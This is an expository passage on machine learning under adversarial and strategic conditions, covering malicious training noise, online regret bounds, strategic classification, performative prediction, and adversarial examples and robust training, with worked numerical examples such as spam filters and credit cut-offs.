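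An adversary can arrange for this to happen. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a model in which an adversary gets to write each training example, input and label both, with probability $\eta$. The other examples come clean from the source. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ on clean cases once $\eta$ reaches

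$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 5%, this is about 4.8%. The limit holds for any number of examples and any amount of computation.

The proof constructs two worlds with identical training data. In a simplified version, a provider has 2,100 training messages, of which a spammer wrote 100, or 4.8%. The other 2,000 are clean, meaning correctly labelled, and 5% of them are about a certain lottery. In one world the lottery is a scam, so the 100 clean lottery messages are labelled "spam", and the spammer adds 100 labelled "legitimate". In the other world the lottery is genuine, so the clean messages are labelled "legitimate", and the spammer adds 100 labelled "spam". Either way, the provider sees 100 of each. It can tell from the contradiction that somebody has interfered, but not which half is false. Whether the filter blocks or accepts lottery messages, it misclassifies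 5% of clean mail in one of the two worlds. A larger sample with the same proportions would contain the same tie.

If the spammer controls slightly less than 4.8% of the examples, the honest labels outnumber his and the provider can get its error below 5%, but it may need a very large sample to see which side has the majority. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the corrupted share is $\Delta$ below the limit, the number of examples required includes a term of order $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$, which quadruples when the distance to the limit is halved.

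A filter that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flag each lottery message errs on only 2.5% of clean mail in both worlds. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but the lottery example shows that this result doesn't. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomising lowers the error in general. Against an adversary who controls a share $\eta$ of the examples, the lowest error one can guarantee is about $\eta/(1-\eta)$ with a deterministic rule and half that with a randomised one, and a reasonable number of examples is enough to get close to it.

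An adversary may also be able to choose which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the adversary above, who can replace only examples picked at random, with a "nasty" one who reads the entire training set first. The nasty adversary can change honest labels instead of having to outnumber them. If 200 of 2,000 messages are about the lottery, he can relabel 100 of them to create a tie. Corrupting 5% of the data thus forces an error of 10%. A spammer who runs a few thousand accounts is more like the first kind, since he can file his own reports but can't alter other people's. An intruder in the provider's database could alter them, so he would be the nasty kind.

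| Share of examples that are wrong | Random flips: factor on the number of examples | Adversary writes a random share: lowest guaranteed error, deterministic rule | Same, randomised rule | Adversary picks which to spoil: deterministic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 4.8% | 1.2 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |

When labels are flipped at random, the provider needs more data but can still get the error as low as it likes. In the other columns, no amount of data makes this possible. These are worst cases, and a clumsy spammer will do less damage. But the worst case doesn't require a spammer. Kearns and Li give hardware faults as a reason for their model. Such faults may be rare, but they can corrupt data in ways that don't follow any known distribution, so it is safer not to assume one.

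### A game in which every label is true

Malicious examples harm a learner by giving it false information, but an adversary who can choose the inputs can do just as much harm without lying.

Suppose a spam filter uses only the share of a message's area that images cover, a number between 0 and 1, and everything above some unknown cut-off is spam. If the training messages are i.i.d., a good cut-off is easy to learn. The filter can set its cut-off at the lowest share found in the training spam, so that it errs only on messages between the true cut-off and its own. For this error to exceed 5%, none of the training messages can have come from the 5% of mail just above the true cut-off. With $m$ messages, the probability of that is at most $0.95^m$, which drops below 5% at $m = 59$. About 60 examples are therefore enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution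 is, as long as it doesn't change.

Now an adversary chooses the messages one at a time. The filter predicts a label for each message and then sees the true label. At the start, the cut-off could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The adversary sends a message with a share of 0.5. If the filter predicts "spam", he declares the message legitimate, so the cut-off must lie above 0.5. Next he sends 0.75. If the filter predicts "legitimate", he declares the message spam, so the cut-off must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. He continues with 0.625, always sending the midpoint of the remaining interval and giving the label that the filter did not predict.

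The filter makes a mistake in every round, yet any cut-off inside the remaining interval fits all the labels so far. After 20 rounds this interval is less than a millionth wide. The provider now knows the cut-off far more precisely than it would after 60 random messages, but the filter has been wrong all 20 times because each new message fell inside the interval that remained. Tossing a coin for each prediction reduces the mistakes to half the rounds, if the adversary must settle on the label before seeing how the coin lands.

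Two measures of the richness of a class of rules capture the difference between the i.i.d. case and this game. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible combination of labels on them. The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cut-offs shatter any single input, since the cut-off can go on either side of it. They don't shatter two, because no cut-off makes the lower one spam and the higher one legitimate, so their VC dimension is 1. A class is learnable from i.i.d. data exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples required grows in proportion to that dimension.

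The *Littlestone dimension*, named after Nick Littlestone, is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can force a mistake every time while some rule in the class still fits all the labels. It differs from the VC dimension in that each input may depend on the labels so far, whereas the VC dimension fixes all the inputs before anyone assigns labels. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep halving the interval where the cut-off might lie. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) uses cut-offs to show how hard prediction against an adversary can be, since they are arguably the simplest class.

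Computers store numbers with finite precision. If the provider records image shares to three decimals, there are about 1,000 possible values, and the interval can't be halved any further after about ten mistakes. An adversary also can't force many mistakes if he has to keep his distance from the cut-off. Suppose that no message comes within 0.01 of it, a distance theorists call a *margin*. A filter that always predicts from the midpoint of the undecided interval at least halves the interval with every mistake, and the interval can't become narrower than 0.01, so the filter makes at most six mistakes. Assuming a margin is natural for photographs of cats and dogs, most of which are clearly one or the other, but much less natural for spam, because spammers have every reason to work as close to the cut-off as they can.

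### What regret guarantees

If an adversary can make any method fail, a guarantee about the number of mistakes is out of reach. Theorists therefore usually compare the learner with the best it could have done by sticking to a single rule. A learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb 1[h_t(x_t) \ne y_t] \;-\; \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb 1[h(x_t) \ne y_t],$$

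the number of mistakes it made with its changing rules $h_t$, minus the number made by the best fixed rule in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's error rate approaches that of the best fixed rule or falls below it. The adversary in the cut-off game denies the learner even this, since some fixed cut-off makes no mistakes at all.

With a finite list of rules, however, a learner can guarantee low regret against any sequence. Suppose the provider has 100 filters, called experts in the literature, and must follow one of them on each of 10,000 messages. The standard method, Hedge, starts by giving every expert a weight of 1. In each round it picks an expert at random with probability proportional to its weight, then reduces the weight of every expert that was wrong, multiplying it by $e^{-a}$ for some small positive number $a$.

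To see why this works, follow the total weight. It starts at 100. If the best expert makes $L^*$ mistakes, its own weight at the end is $e^{-aL^*}$, so the total is at least that. On the other hand, whenever the method has a high chance of a mistake, much of the weight sits on experts that are wrong, and the total shrinks accordingly. If $L$ is the expected number of mistakes the method makes, the final total is at most $100\,e^{-aL + a^2T/8}$. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

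$$L \le L^* + \frac{\ln 100}{a} + \frac{aT}{8}.$$

For $T = 10{,}000$ the best choice is $a \approx 0.061$, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 6%. Both extra terms are then about 76, and the method makes at most 152 more mistakes than the best expert, or 1.5% of the rounds. The argument uses no assumption about where the messages come from. The adversary may know the method and everything that has happened so far, as long as he can't foresee which expert the method will pick at random in the current round.

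The guarantee is relative to $L^*$, though, and $L^*$ can be large. If the best of the 100 filters gets 4,000 messages wrong, the provider may get up to 4,152 wrong and still be within the guarantee. If an adversary decides every label by tossing a coin, everyone is wrong about half the time, and regret is low because nobody could have done better. Regret can also be low when much better performance was possible. If one filter is perfect on the first 5,000 messages and always wrong afterwards, a second is the reverse, and the other 98 are wrong half the time throughout, then every fixed choice makes 5,000 mistakes. The theorem therefore permits 5,152, although switching filters once would have avoided them all. Under concept drift, the best *fixed* rule is often a poor benchmark.

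Regret can also be misleading when the adversary reacts. It compares the provider's mistakes with those a fixed filter would have made on the messages that actually arrived. But the spammer wrote those messages to get past the filters in use at the time, and would have written different ones if the provider had stuck to another filter. So a fixed filter may look excellent in hindsight only because nobody was attacking it.

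### Opponents who cannot aim precisely

Hedge needs a finite list of rules. One could run it on 100 evenly spaced cut-offs, but an adversary who knows the list can send all his messages in the gap between two of them, where none of the 100 may work well. This attack requires precise control over the inputs. In *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) study an adversary with slightly less control. In each round he chooses a distribution instead of a single input, and the input is drawn at random from it. He may choose any distribution that does not give any region more than $1/\sigma$ times the probability it would have if all inputs were equally likely. With $\sigma = 1$ he can only send uniformly random inputs, and as $\sigma$ approaches zero he regains full control.

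In the cut-off game, $\sigma = 0.01$ means he must spread each message over a range at least 0.01 wide. He can play as before while the undecided interval is wider than that. Once the interval has shrunk to 0.0001, at most one message in 100 lands inside it, and the filter classifies all the others correctly.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that for any class with VC dimension $d$, regret against such an opponent is of order

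$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\log(1/\sigma)},$$

up to smaller terms, and that no method can do much better in general. The Littlestone dimension no longer appears. For cut-offs, with 10,000 rounds and $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula gives about 215 extra mistakes if one ignores constants. Making the opponent's aim a hundred times better raises this only to about 300.

The proof is hard mainly because the opponent can choose each distribution after seeing all earlier inputs and everything the learner has done, so the inputs can depend on each other in complicated ways. To handle this dependence, the proof uses a much larger pool of independent, uniformly random inputs, roughly $1/\sigma$ for each round. One can construct this pool so that, with high probability, it contains every input the opponent's distributions produce. If few inputs in the pool fall into the gaps between the rules on the learner's finite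 list, then few of the opponent's inputs do, so the learner can safely run Hedge on that list.

*Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) shows that even exponentially small noise makes linear rules learnable in this setting, although their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The paper also places the i.i.d. source and the worst-case adversary at two ends of a range, with various restricted opponents in between. One of these opponents must draw inputs from a fixed distribution but can label them maliciously. The difficulty of achieving low regret depends on how the opponent chooses the inputs, and very little on how it chooses the labels. Low regret can still mean many errors, however, because regret is measured against the best fixed rule, and malicious labels make that rule worse too.

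Montasser and colleagues reach similar bounds without restricting the opponent. Instead, they relax the comparison by counting a fixed rule as wrong on a message unless it gives that message's correct label to everything within a distance $\gamma$ of it. For cut-offs with $\gamma = 0.01$, their bound is about 220 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. But if the opponent sends only messages within 0.01 of the true cut-off, even the true rule counts as wrong every time, so the bound no longer limits the number of mistakes.

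Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that the impossibility results for worst-case adversaries are brittle. That seems right where natural variation disturbs the input, as when somebody holds a doctored sign up to a camera in changing light. It is less convincing for text, because a spammer's words arrive exactly as he typed them. If a filter registers which of 1,000 words a message contains, there are $2^{1000}$ possible messages, and a spammer who can pick any one of them has $\sigma = 2^{-1000}$. With $d$ around 1,000, and again ignoring constants, the formula exceeds the number of rounds until about 700,000 messages have arrived. The theory still guarantees low regret eventually, but it gives no useful guarantee before then.

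### Accuracy, confidence and redundancy under attack

Most figures engineers use to describe a deployed model are averages over data from a fixed source, so they are good measures of risk but often poor measures of security.

A spammer needs only one kind of message that gets through, however low the filter's error rate on old mail. The filter's protection depends on how hard it is for him to find one that still sells his product, and test accuracy is a poor measure of that difficulty. For example, an image classifier with excellent test accuracy can fail on an ordinary picture after a change too small to notice.

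A *confidence score* has the same weakness. Suppose a filter gives 10,000 messages a 99% probability of being legitimate, and 9,900 of them are. The score is well calibrated for that mail. Then a spammer finds one of the 100 exceptions and sends a million copies. About 99% of the 1,010,000 messages with this score are now spam, but the filter still gives each one a 99% probability of being legitimate. If the filter adds up word weights, the spammer may also be able to raise the score by appending innocent words, so a very high score can result from his efforts to evade the filter. A rule that sends only low-confidence messages to a human reviewer will miss his mail.

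*Redundancy* means using several detectors so that one catches what another misses. If five detectors each miss 10% of spam, and their misses are independent, all five miss the same message with probability

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one time in 100,000. Independence does nearly all the work in this calculation. Suppose instead that 5% of spam is of a kind that all five miss, perhaps because they were trained on the same old mail, and that they miss about 5.3% of the rest independently. Each detector still misses 10% overall, so tests of the individual detectors look the same as before. But together they now miss 5%, or one message in 20.

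That is the effect of shared blind spots when nobody is looking for them. An attacker does look for them, and once he has found the 5%, he sends nothing else. Even if the misses are independent, one in 100,000 of his drafts gets past all five detectors, and a program can write 100,000 drafts. He may need fewer if he can test his drafts against each detector separately, because he can change one until it gets past the first detector, then change it further until it also gets past the next. At a 10% success rate he needs about ten tries per detector, or 50 in total, provided the later changes don't undo the earlier ones. Redundancy is still worth having because it makes his search longer. But 100,000 is at best the number of drafts he has to try, so it doesn't give the odds that an attack will fail.

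The same applies to a single very good filter. Suppose it stops 99.9% of attempts, independently of each other. The probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

After 3,000 attempts it is 95%. To keep the probability below 1% for 1,000 attempts, the filter would have to stop 99.999% of them.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If the spammer resends the same message to a deterministic filter, he gets the same answer every time, so 1,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. If he learns from each failure, he does better than the formula predicts. Coin tosses halved the damage from malicious training data, but a randomised filter that tosses a new coin for every message gives the spammer another chance each time he resends. If it blocks a certain message 90% of the time, 22 copies are enough for a 90% chance that one gets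 through. The provider can avoid this by tossing the coin once for each distinct text and keeping the result, though the spammer can then change a word and try again.

Finally, the spammer can reuse a message that gets through. Suppose he needs 1,000 drafts to find one that passes, and then sends a million copies of it before the provider reacts. The filter blocks 99.9% of his independent attempts, but because it blocks none of the copies, it blocks only about 0.1% of all his mail.

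## What happens when people respond to the model?

Unlike a spammer, who wants the filter to fail, most people who react to a model only want something such as a loan or a place at a school. If they know what improves their chances, they will supply it wherever that is easy. This alone can break the link between past and future data, even when nobody means any harm.

### Applicants who can add 20 points

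Suppose a lender finds that applicants with a credit score of 600 or more repay often enough to be worth lending to, and that those below 600 don't, so it approves everyone who scores at least 600. Applicants then learn that moving balances between credit cards just before applying adds 20 points to their score. Doing this doesn't make them more likely to repay. Those between 580 and 599 use the trick and get loans, so the cut-off of 600 now acts as a cut-off of 580. This is a case of concept drift, because the repayment rate at a score of 605 has fallen now that some of the applicants with that score would have had 585 without the trick.

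The lender can restore its accuracy by moving the cut-off to 620. With the trick, an applicant at 600 just reaches the new cut-off and an applicant at 599 doesn't, so the lender approves exactly the people it originally wanted. But everyone between 600 and 619 now has to use the trick to get a loan they would have got if nobody had gamed the score. If there are 1,000 of them and they all use the trick, which costs \$100 in fees, they spend \$100,000 in total. If 100 of them are too honest to use it or have never heard of it, the lender turns away 100 good borrowers.

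Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe such cases as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his features, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth $+1$ to him and rejection $-1$, so he will change his features to get accepted if doing so costs less than 2. Jury is rewarded when her decision is right for his *original* features. If each point of credit score costs 0.099, Contestant will raise his score by up to 20 points to be accepted. Jury's best policy is then the same as the lender's, which is to find the best cut-off for unaltered scores and raise it by 20 points.

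The same approach works with many features if the cost of moving from $x$ to $y$ is a weighted sum of the changes, $\alpha \cdot (y - x)$, or zero if that sum is negative. Contestant can then move at no cost between any two profiles with the same $\alpha \cdot x$, so Jury gains nothing by telling them apart. She only has to pick a cut-off on that number, which is easy even if the true rule is very hard to learn. For arbitrary costs, however, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient general method.

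They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a low cost to features a spammer can change without losing revenue, such as the number of words, and a high cost to features he needs, such as the link to his site. The method beat a standard linear classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when the costs it assumed were somewhat wrong. But the experiment only simulated the gaming, by computing each spammer's best response from a cost formula, and real spammers may have options the formula leaves out.

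A lender could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt this is reliable, because the rule can leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions.

### Who pays for the higher cut-off

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses two ways to measure the burden on honest applicants. The first, which it attributes to Milli and colleagues, is the "social burden", the least effort a qualified person would need to be accepted, whether or not she makes that effort. The second counts only the effort people actually make. If the lender's 1,000 applicants are spread evenly from 600 to 619, their average social burden is 10.5 points. An applicant who gives up adds to the first measure but not to the second, so the second can understate the burden of a rule that discourages good borrowers.

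Gaming is also easier for some people than for others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) uses the SAT, the American college admissions test, as its example, and assumes that one group has more resources and opportunity to raise its scores than the other. In the credit example, no single cut-off is right for both groups if one can add 20 points and the other only 5. A cut-off of 620 is effectively 600 for the first group and 615 for the second, so it shuts out good borrowers in the second group. A cut-off of 605 is right for the second group but is effectively 585 for the first.

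Some people respond to a model by changing their circumstances rather than by tricking it. *Induced Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Chen and Wei, 2021) describes an applicant with \$20,000 in savings and \$40,000 of debt who learns that a lender's model penalises debt more than it rewards savings. She uses all her savings to halve her debt. This may make her a better risk, because she pays less interest, or a worse one, because she has nothing left for emergencies. The lender can't tell which from its old data, since few applicants in it had rearranged their finances in response to the model.

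Economists had noticed the general problem long before. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so one can't predict the effects of a new policy from relationships estimated under an old one (the Lucas critique). For example, high inflation may have gone with low unemployment in the past. If a government then creates inflation on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it, and the relationship disappears.

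### When the forecast changes the outcome

People's responses can also change the outcome itself. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes economic forecasting impossible, because any sufficiently authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Grunberg and Modigliani, and independently Simon, gave in 1954, which was that a forecast can account for people's responses and still come true. Suppose a traffic app predicts what share of drivers will take a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if the prediction is high, so that a prediction $\hat y$ leads to an actual share of $0.8 - 0.6\hat y$. A prediction of 20% leads to 68% and a prediction of 80% leads to 32%, but a prediction of 50% leads to 50%. Some prediction must come true whenever the actual share depends continuously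 on the predicted one. If we plot the actual share against the predicted share, a continuous curve from the left side of the square to the right side has to meet the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ of cases $z$, each with its features and outcome. Strategic classification is a special case. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case, a model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

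$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{z \sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that the deployed model produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{z \sim \mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The data change with each candidate model in the first formula but stay the same for every candidate in the second, as they do when a company retrains on last month's records. So a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged.

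Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people don't react too strongly. The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the *sensitivity*, which limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. This movement is the average distance the old cases would have to shift to become the new ones. The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters, and the *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. If the parameters change by $r$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon r$. This changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$, which moves the best parameters by at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$. Under the condition, each round of retraining therefore changes the model by less than the round before, and the changes shrink toward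 zero.

Suppose a rental website publishes a single number $\theta$, its forecast of the average rent in thousands of dollars, and landlords take the forecast into account, so that the average rent becomes $1 + a\theta$. With squared error, the best forecast is the rent just observed, so retraining gives

$$\theta' = 1 + a\theta.$$

For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, and the condition for a positive $a$ is $a < 1$. With $a = 0.5$ and a first forecast of 0, the forecasts go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, each time halving the distance to 2, where the forecast is exactly right. With $a = 1.2$ they go 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and reach about 187 after 20 rounds, even though each new forecast fits the latest data perfectly. The equation still has a solution, $\theta = -5$, but retraining moves away from it, and rent can't be negative anyway.

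Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with credit records for 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as how many credit lines they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted these features a little, but did not settle when they adjusted them a lot. As in the Apontador experiment, a formula generated the responses to the model, although the records were real.

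### A stable model can be a bad one

A stable model passes every test that can be run on current data, but another model might do better once deployed. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same numbers fit a school where half the pupils did well last year and half did badly. Without the model's predictions, 70% of the first half and 30% of the second would pass this year's exam. The model predicts a pass rate of $50\% + \theta$ for the first half and $50\% - \theta$ for the second. Teachers give more attention to pupils who are expected to pass, which raises the first half's actual pass rate by $0.2\,\theta$ and lowers the second half's by the same amount.

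Retraining settles at $\theta = 25\%$, where the model predicts 75% and 25% for the two groups and these are the actual rates. But the model with the lowest average squared error has $\theta = 33\%$. It predicts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the model at $\theta = 25\%$, because its exaggerated predictions make the results more extreme, and more extreme results are easier to predict.

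Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, where a model reduces its error by pushing the population towards something easier to fit. In *learning*, it does so by fitting the population better. The more "accurate" model is worse for the weaker pupils. Perdomo (2025) argues similarly in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that one can always find accurate predictions efficiently, regardless of how they affect the outcomes, but that those predictions are often undesirable.

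Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the sensitivity is small compared with the strong convexity. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples without such a limit in which the stable model has the highest loss of all models when each is tested on the data it produces.

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a school helps a pupil if her predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and that she graduates if and only if she gets help. A prediction of 0 leads to help, so she graduates, and retraining changes the prediction to 1. The school then stops helping, similar pupils fail to graduate the next year, and retraining changes the prediction back to 0, so the cycle repeats forever. The theorem doesn't apply because the outcome jumps at the cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026)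 cites evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin, where the graduation rate of public school students is discontinuous at the score below which schools offer support.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the school pick at random from several models. They prove that if an online method has low regret, the uniform mixture of all the models it produces is approximately stable, however people respond. In the school example, a method that adjusts its prediction in small steps eventually moves back and forth across 0.5. The pupil gets help and graduates when the prediction is 0.49, but does neither when it is 0.51. The average squared error is 0.26, and the best fixed prediction for the same pupils, 0.5, would have had an error of 0.25, so the mixture is very nearly stable. But it is about as useful as having no information, because it gives every pupil a roughly even chance of graduating.

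In practice a model's own influence comes on top of changes from outside. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, adds the two into one total $C_T$, the distance the distribution has moved over $T$ steps. The gap between measured performance so far and expected performance on the next step is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \frac{C_T}{T}.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second term is the average movement per step. If people react to each update as strongly as to the last, the second term stays the same even as more data come in.

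### Spam filtering as a game

Hostile responses only partly fit the same framework. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This assumption fails if a spammer has thought of a new trick between the two deployments.

*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, models a spammer who changes his messages to get past a filter. Each change takes effort, and he looks for the set of changes that gets a message through with the least effort. Anyone who knows how much effort each change takes can work out what he will do and adjust the filter in advance. Suppose there are 100 copies of a known spam message, and only 10 other messages, all legitimate, use a wording that the filter lets through. If that wording is the spammer's easiest disguise, he will switch all 100 copies to it. Then 100 of the 110 messages with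 that wording will be spam, so the filter should block them, even though every past example was legitimate.

The new filter anticipates only the spammer's response to the old filter. He can respond to the new one as well, perhaps with his next-easiest disguise. Hardt and colleagues describe early work of this kind as treating the game as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. This description fits spam better than it fits their counterexample, school admissions, where a good student and a good college both gain when the student is admitted.

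### Why many small changes add up

An *adversarial example* is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an accurate classifier fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and it applies even to the simplest models.

Take a linear model that adds up 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker may change every pixel by at most 0.05, which is hard to see. He raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. Each change moves the score by only $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, but all of them push in the same direction, so the score moves by

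$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5.$$

This is enough to raise the score from $-2.5$ to $+2.5$, or the probability from 8% to 92% if the model uses the usual logistic formula.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.05 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.05.$$

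The attacker's changes are no larger than the random noise but have a hundred times the effect. This factor is the square root of the number of features, so it increases with the resolution of the picture. A test with random noise would therefore provide very little evidence about this model's safety.

A neural network is nonlinear, but for small changes to its input it often behaves roughly like a linear model. The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and uses these slopes in place of a linear model's weights.

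### Training against the worst case

The most widely used defence is to train on such attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), replaced the average loss with the average *worst-case* loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ to each picture $x$ that raises the loss the most without changing any pixel by more than $r$. The outer part picks the parameters with the lowest average loss after these attacks.

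For a linear model, the attack just described solves the inner problem exactly. It lowers the score for the correct class by $r\sum_i |w_i|$, so adversarial training discourages the model from spreading its decision over many small weights. For a neural network, adversarial training approximates the maximum by taking a series of small steps that increase the loss, returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. With ten steps per picture, training takes roughly ten times as long.

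Unlike last month's attacks collected for retraining, the attacks in the formula are responses to the model being trained, so the objective resembles performative optimality more than stability. But the formula still assumes that the pictures $x$ come from a fixed distribution $P$ and that the attacker stays within $r$. Training against changes of 0.03 per pixel doesn't prepare a model for a sticker on a road sign, let alone for a spam message rewritten from scratch.

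Researchers can also overestimate how well a defence works if their attack is too weak to find the inputs that cause the most error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the model's gradients hard for an attacker to use, and attacks designed to get around this broke six completely and one partly.

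### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained models usually do worse on ordinary pictures. Researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a classification task in which the two conflict. Each input has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to flip. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with an average of $+0.03$ in one class and $-0.03$ in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can turn $+0.03$ into $-0.03$, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time.

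A rule that uses only the sturdy feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, any rule more accurate than this on ordinary inputs is less accurate under attack. If the sturdy feature is right with probability $p$ and a rule's error on ordinary inputs is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most $e\,p/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.95$, a rule that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

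Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), studied a case in which one rule is both accurate and robust, but learning it takes more examples than learning a rule that is only accurate. Suppose each of 10,000 features averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. A single example from the first class, used as the list of weights, classifies new inputs correctly more than 99.9% of the time. The typical score for a new member of that class is 10,000, give or take about 2,500.

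But the weights are mostly noise, which the attacker can exploit. Their average size is about 4, so changes of 0.5 per feature lower the score by about 20,000, and the attack nearly always succeeds. Averaging ten examples instead cancels much of the noise and reduces the average size of the weights to 1.5. The attack then lowers the score by about 7,500 out of 10,000, and the rule is still right more than 99% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in cases like this, where the noise grows suitably with the number of features $d$, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, whatever the learning method.

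Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes don't overlap as the faint features do. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found that any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value. The usual attack can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. If classes are more than twice the attack's range apart, no picture is within range of two classes, so a rule that gives every picture within range of a class that class's label can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods.

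This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample can be well separated even if the classes overlap. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, practically every pair from different classes would differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features, far more than the attacker's 0.06. Yet Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy trade off in that distribution. A better reason to think that a robust and accurate rule exists for photographs is that people seem to have one, since they rarely notice the attacks, let alone fall for them. But this doesn't show how much data a machine would need to learn the rule, so the result of Schmidt and colleagues may matter more in practice than that of Tsipras and colleagues.

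Progress on the benchmarks fits this reading fairly well. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, Madry and colleagues' model classified 87% of ordinary pictures and 46% of attacked ones correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), raised both figures, to about 94% and 74%, using far more computation and a lot of synthetic training data. Later in 2024, *MeanSparse*, by Amini and colleagues, reported 75% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and 62% on attacked pictures from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where the changes were up to 4/255. Models from 2025 and 2026 may have passed these figures.

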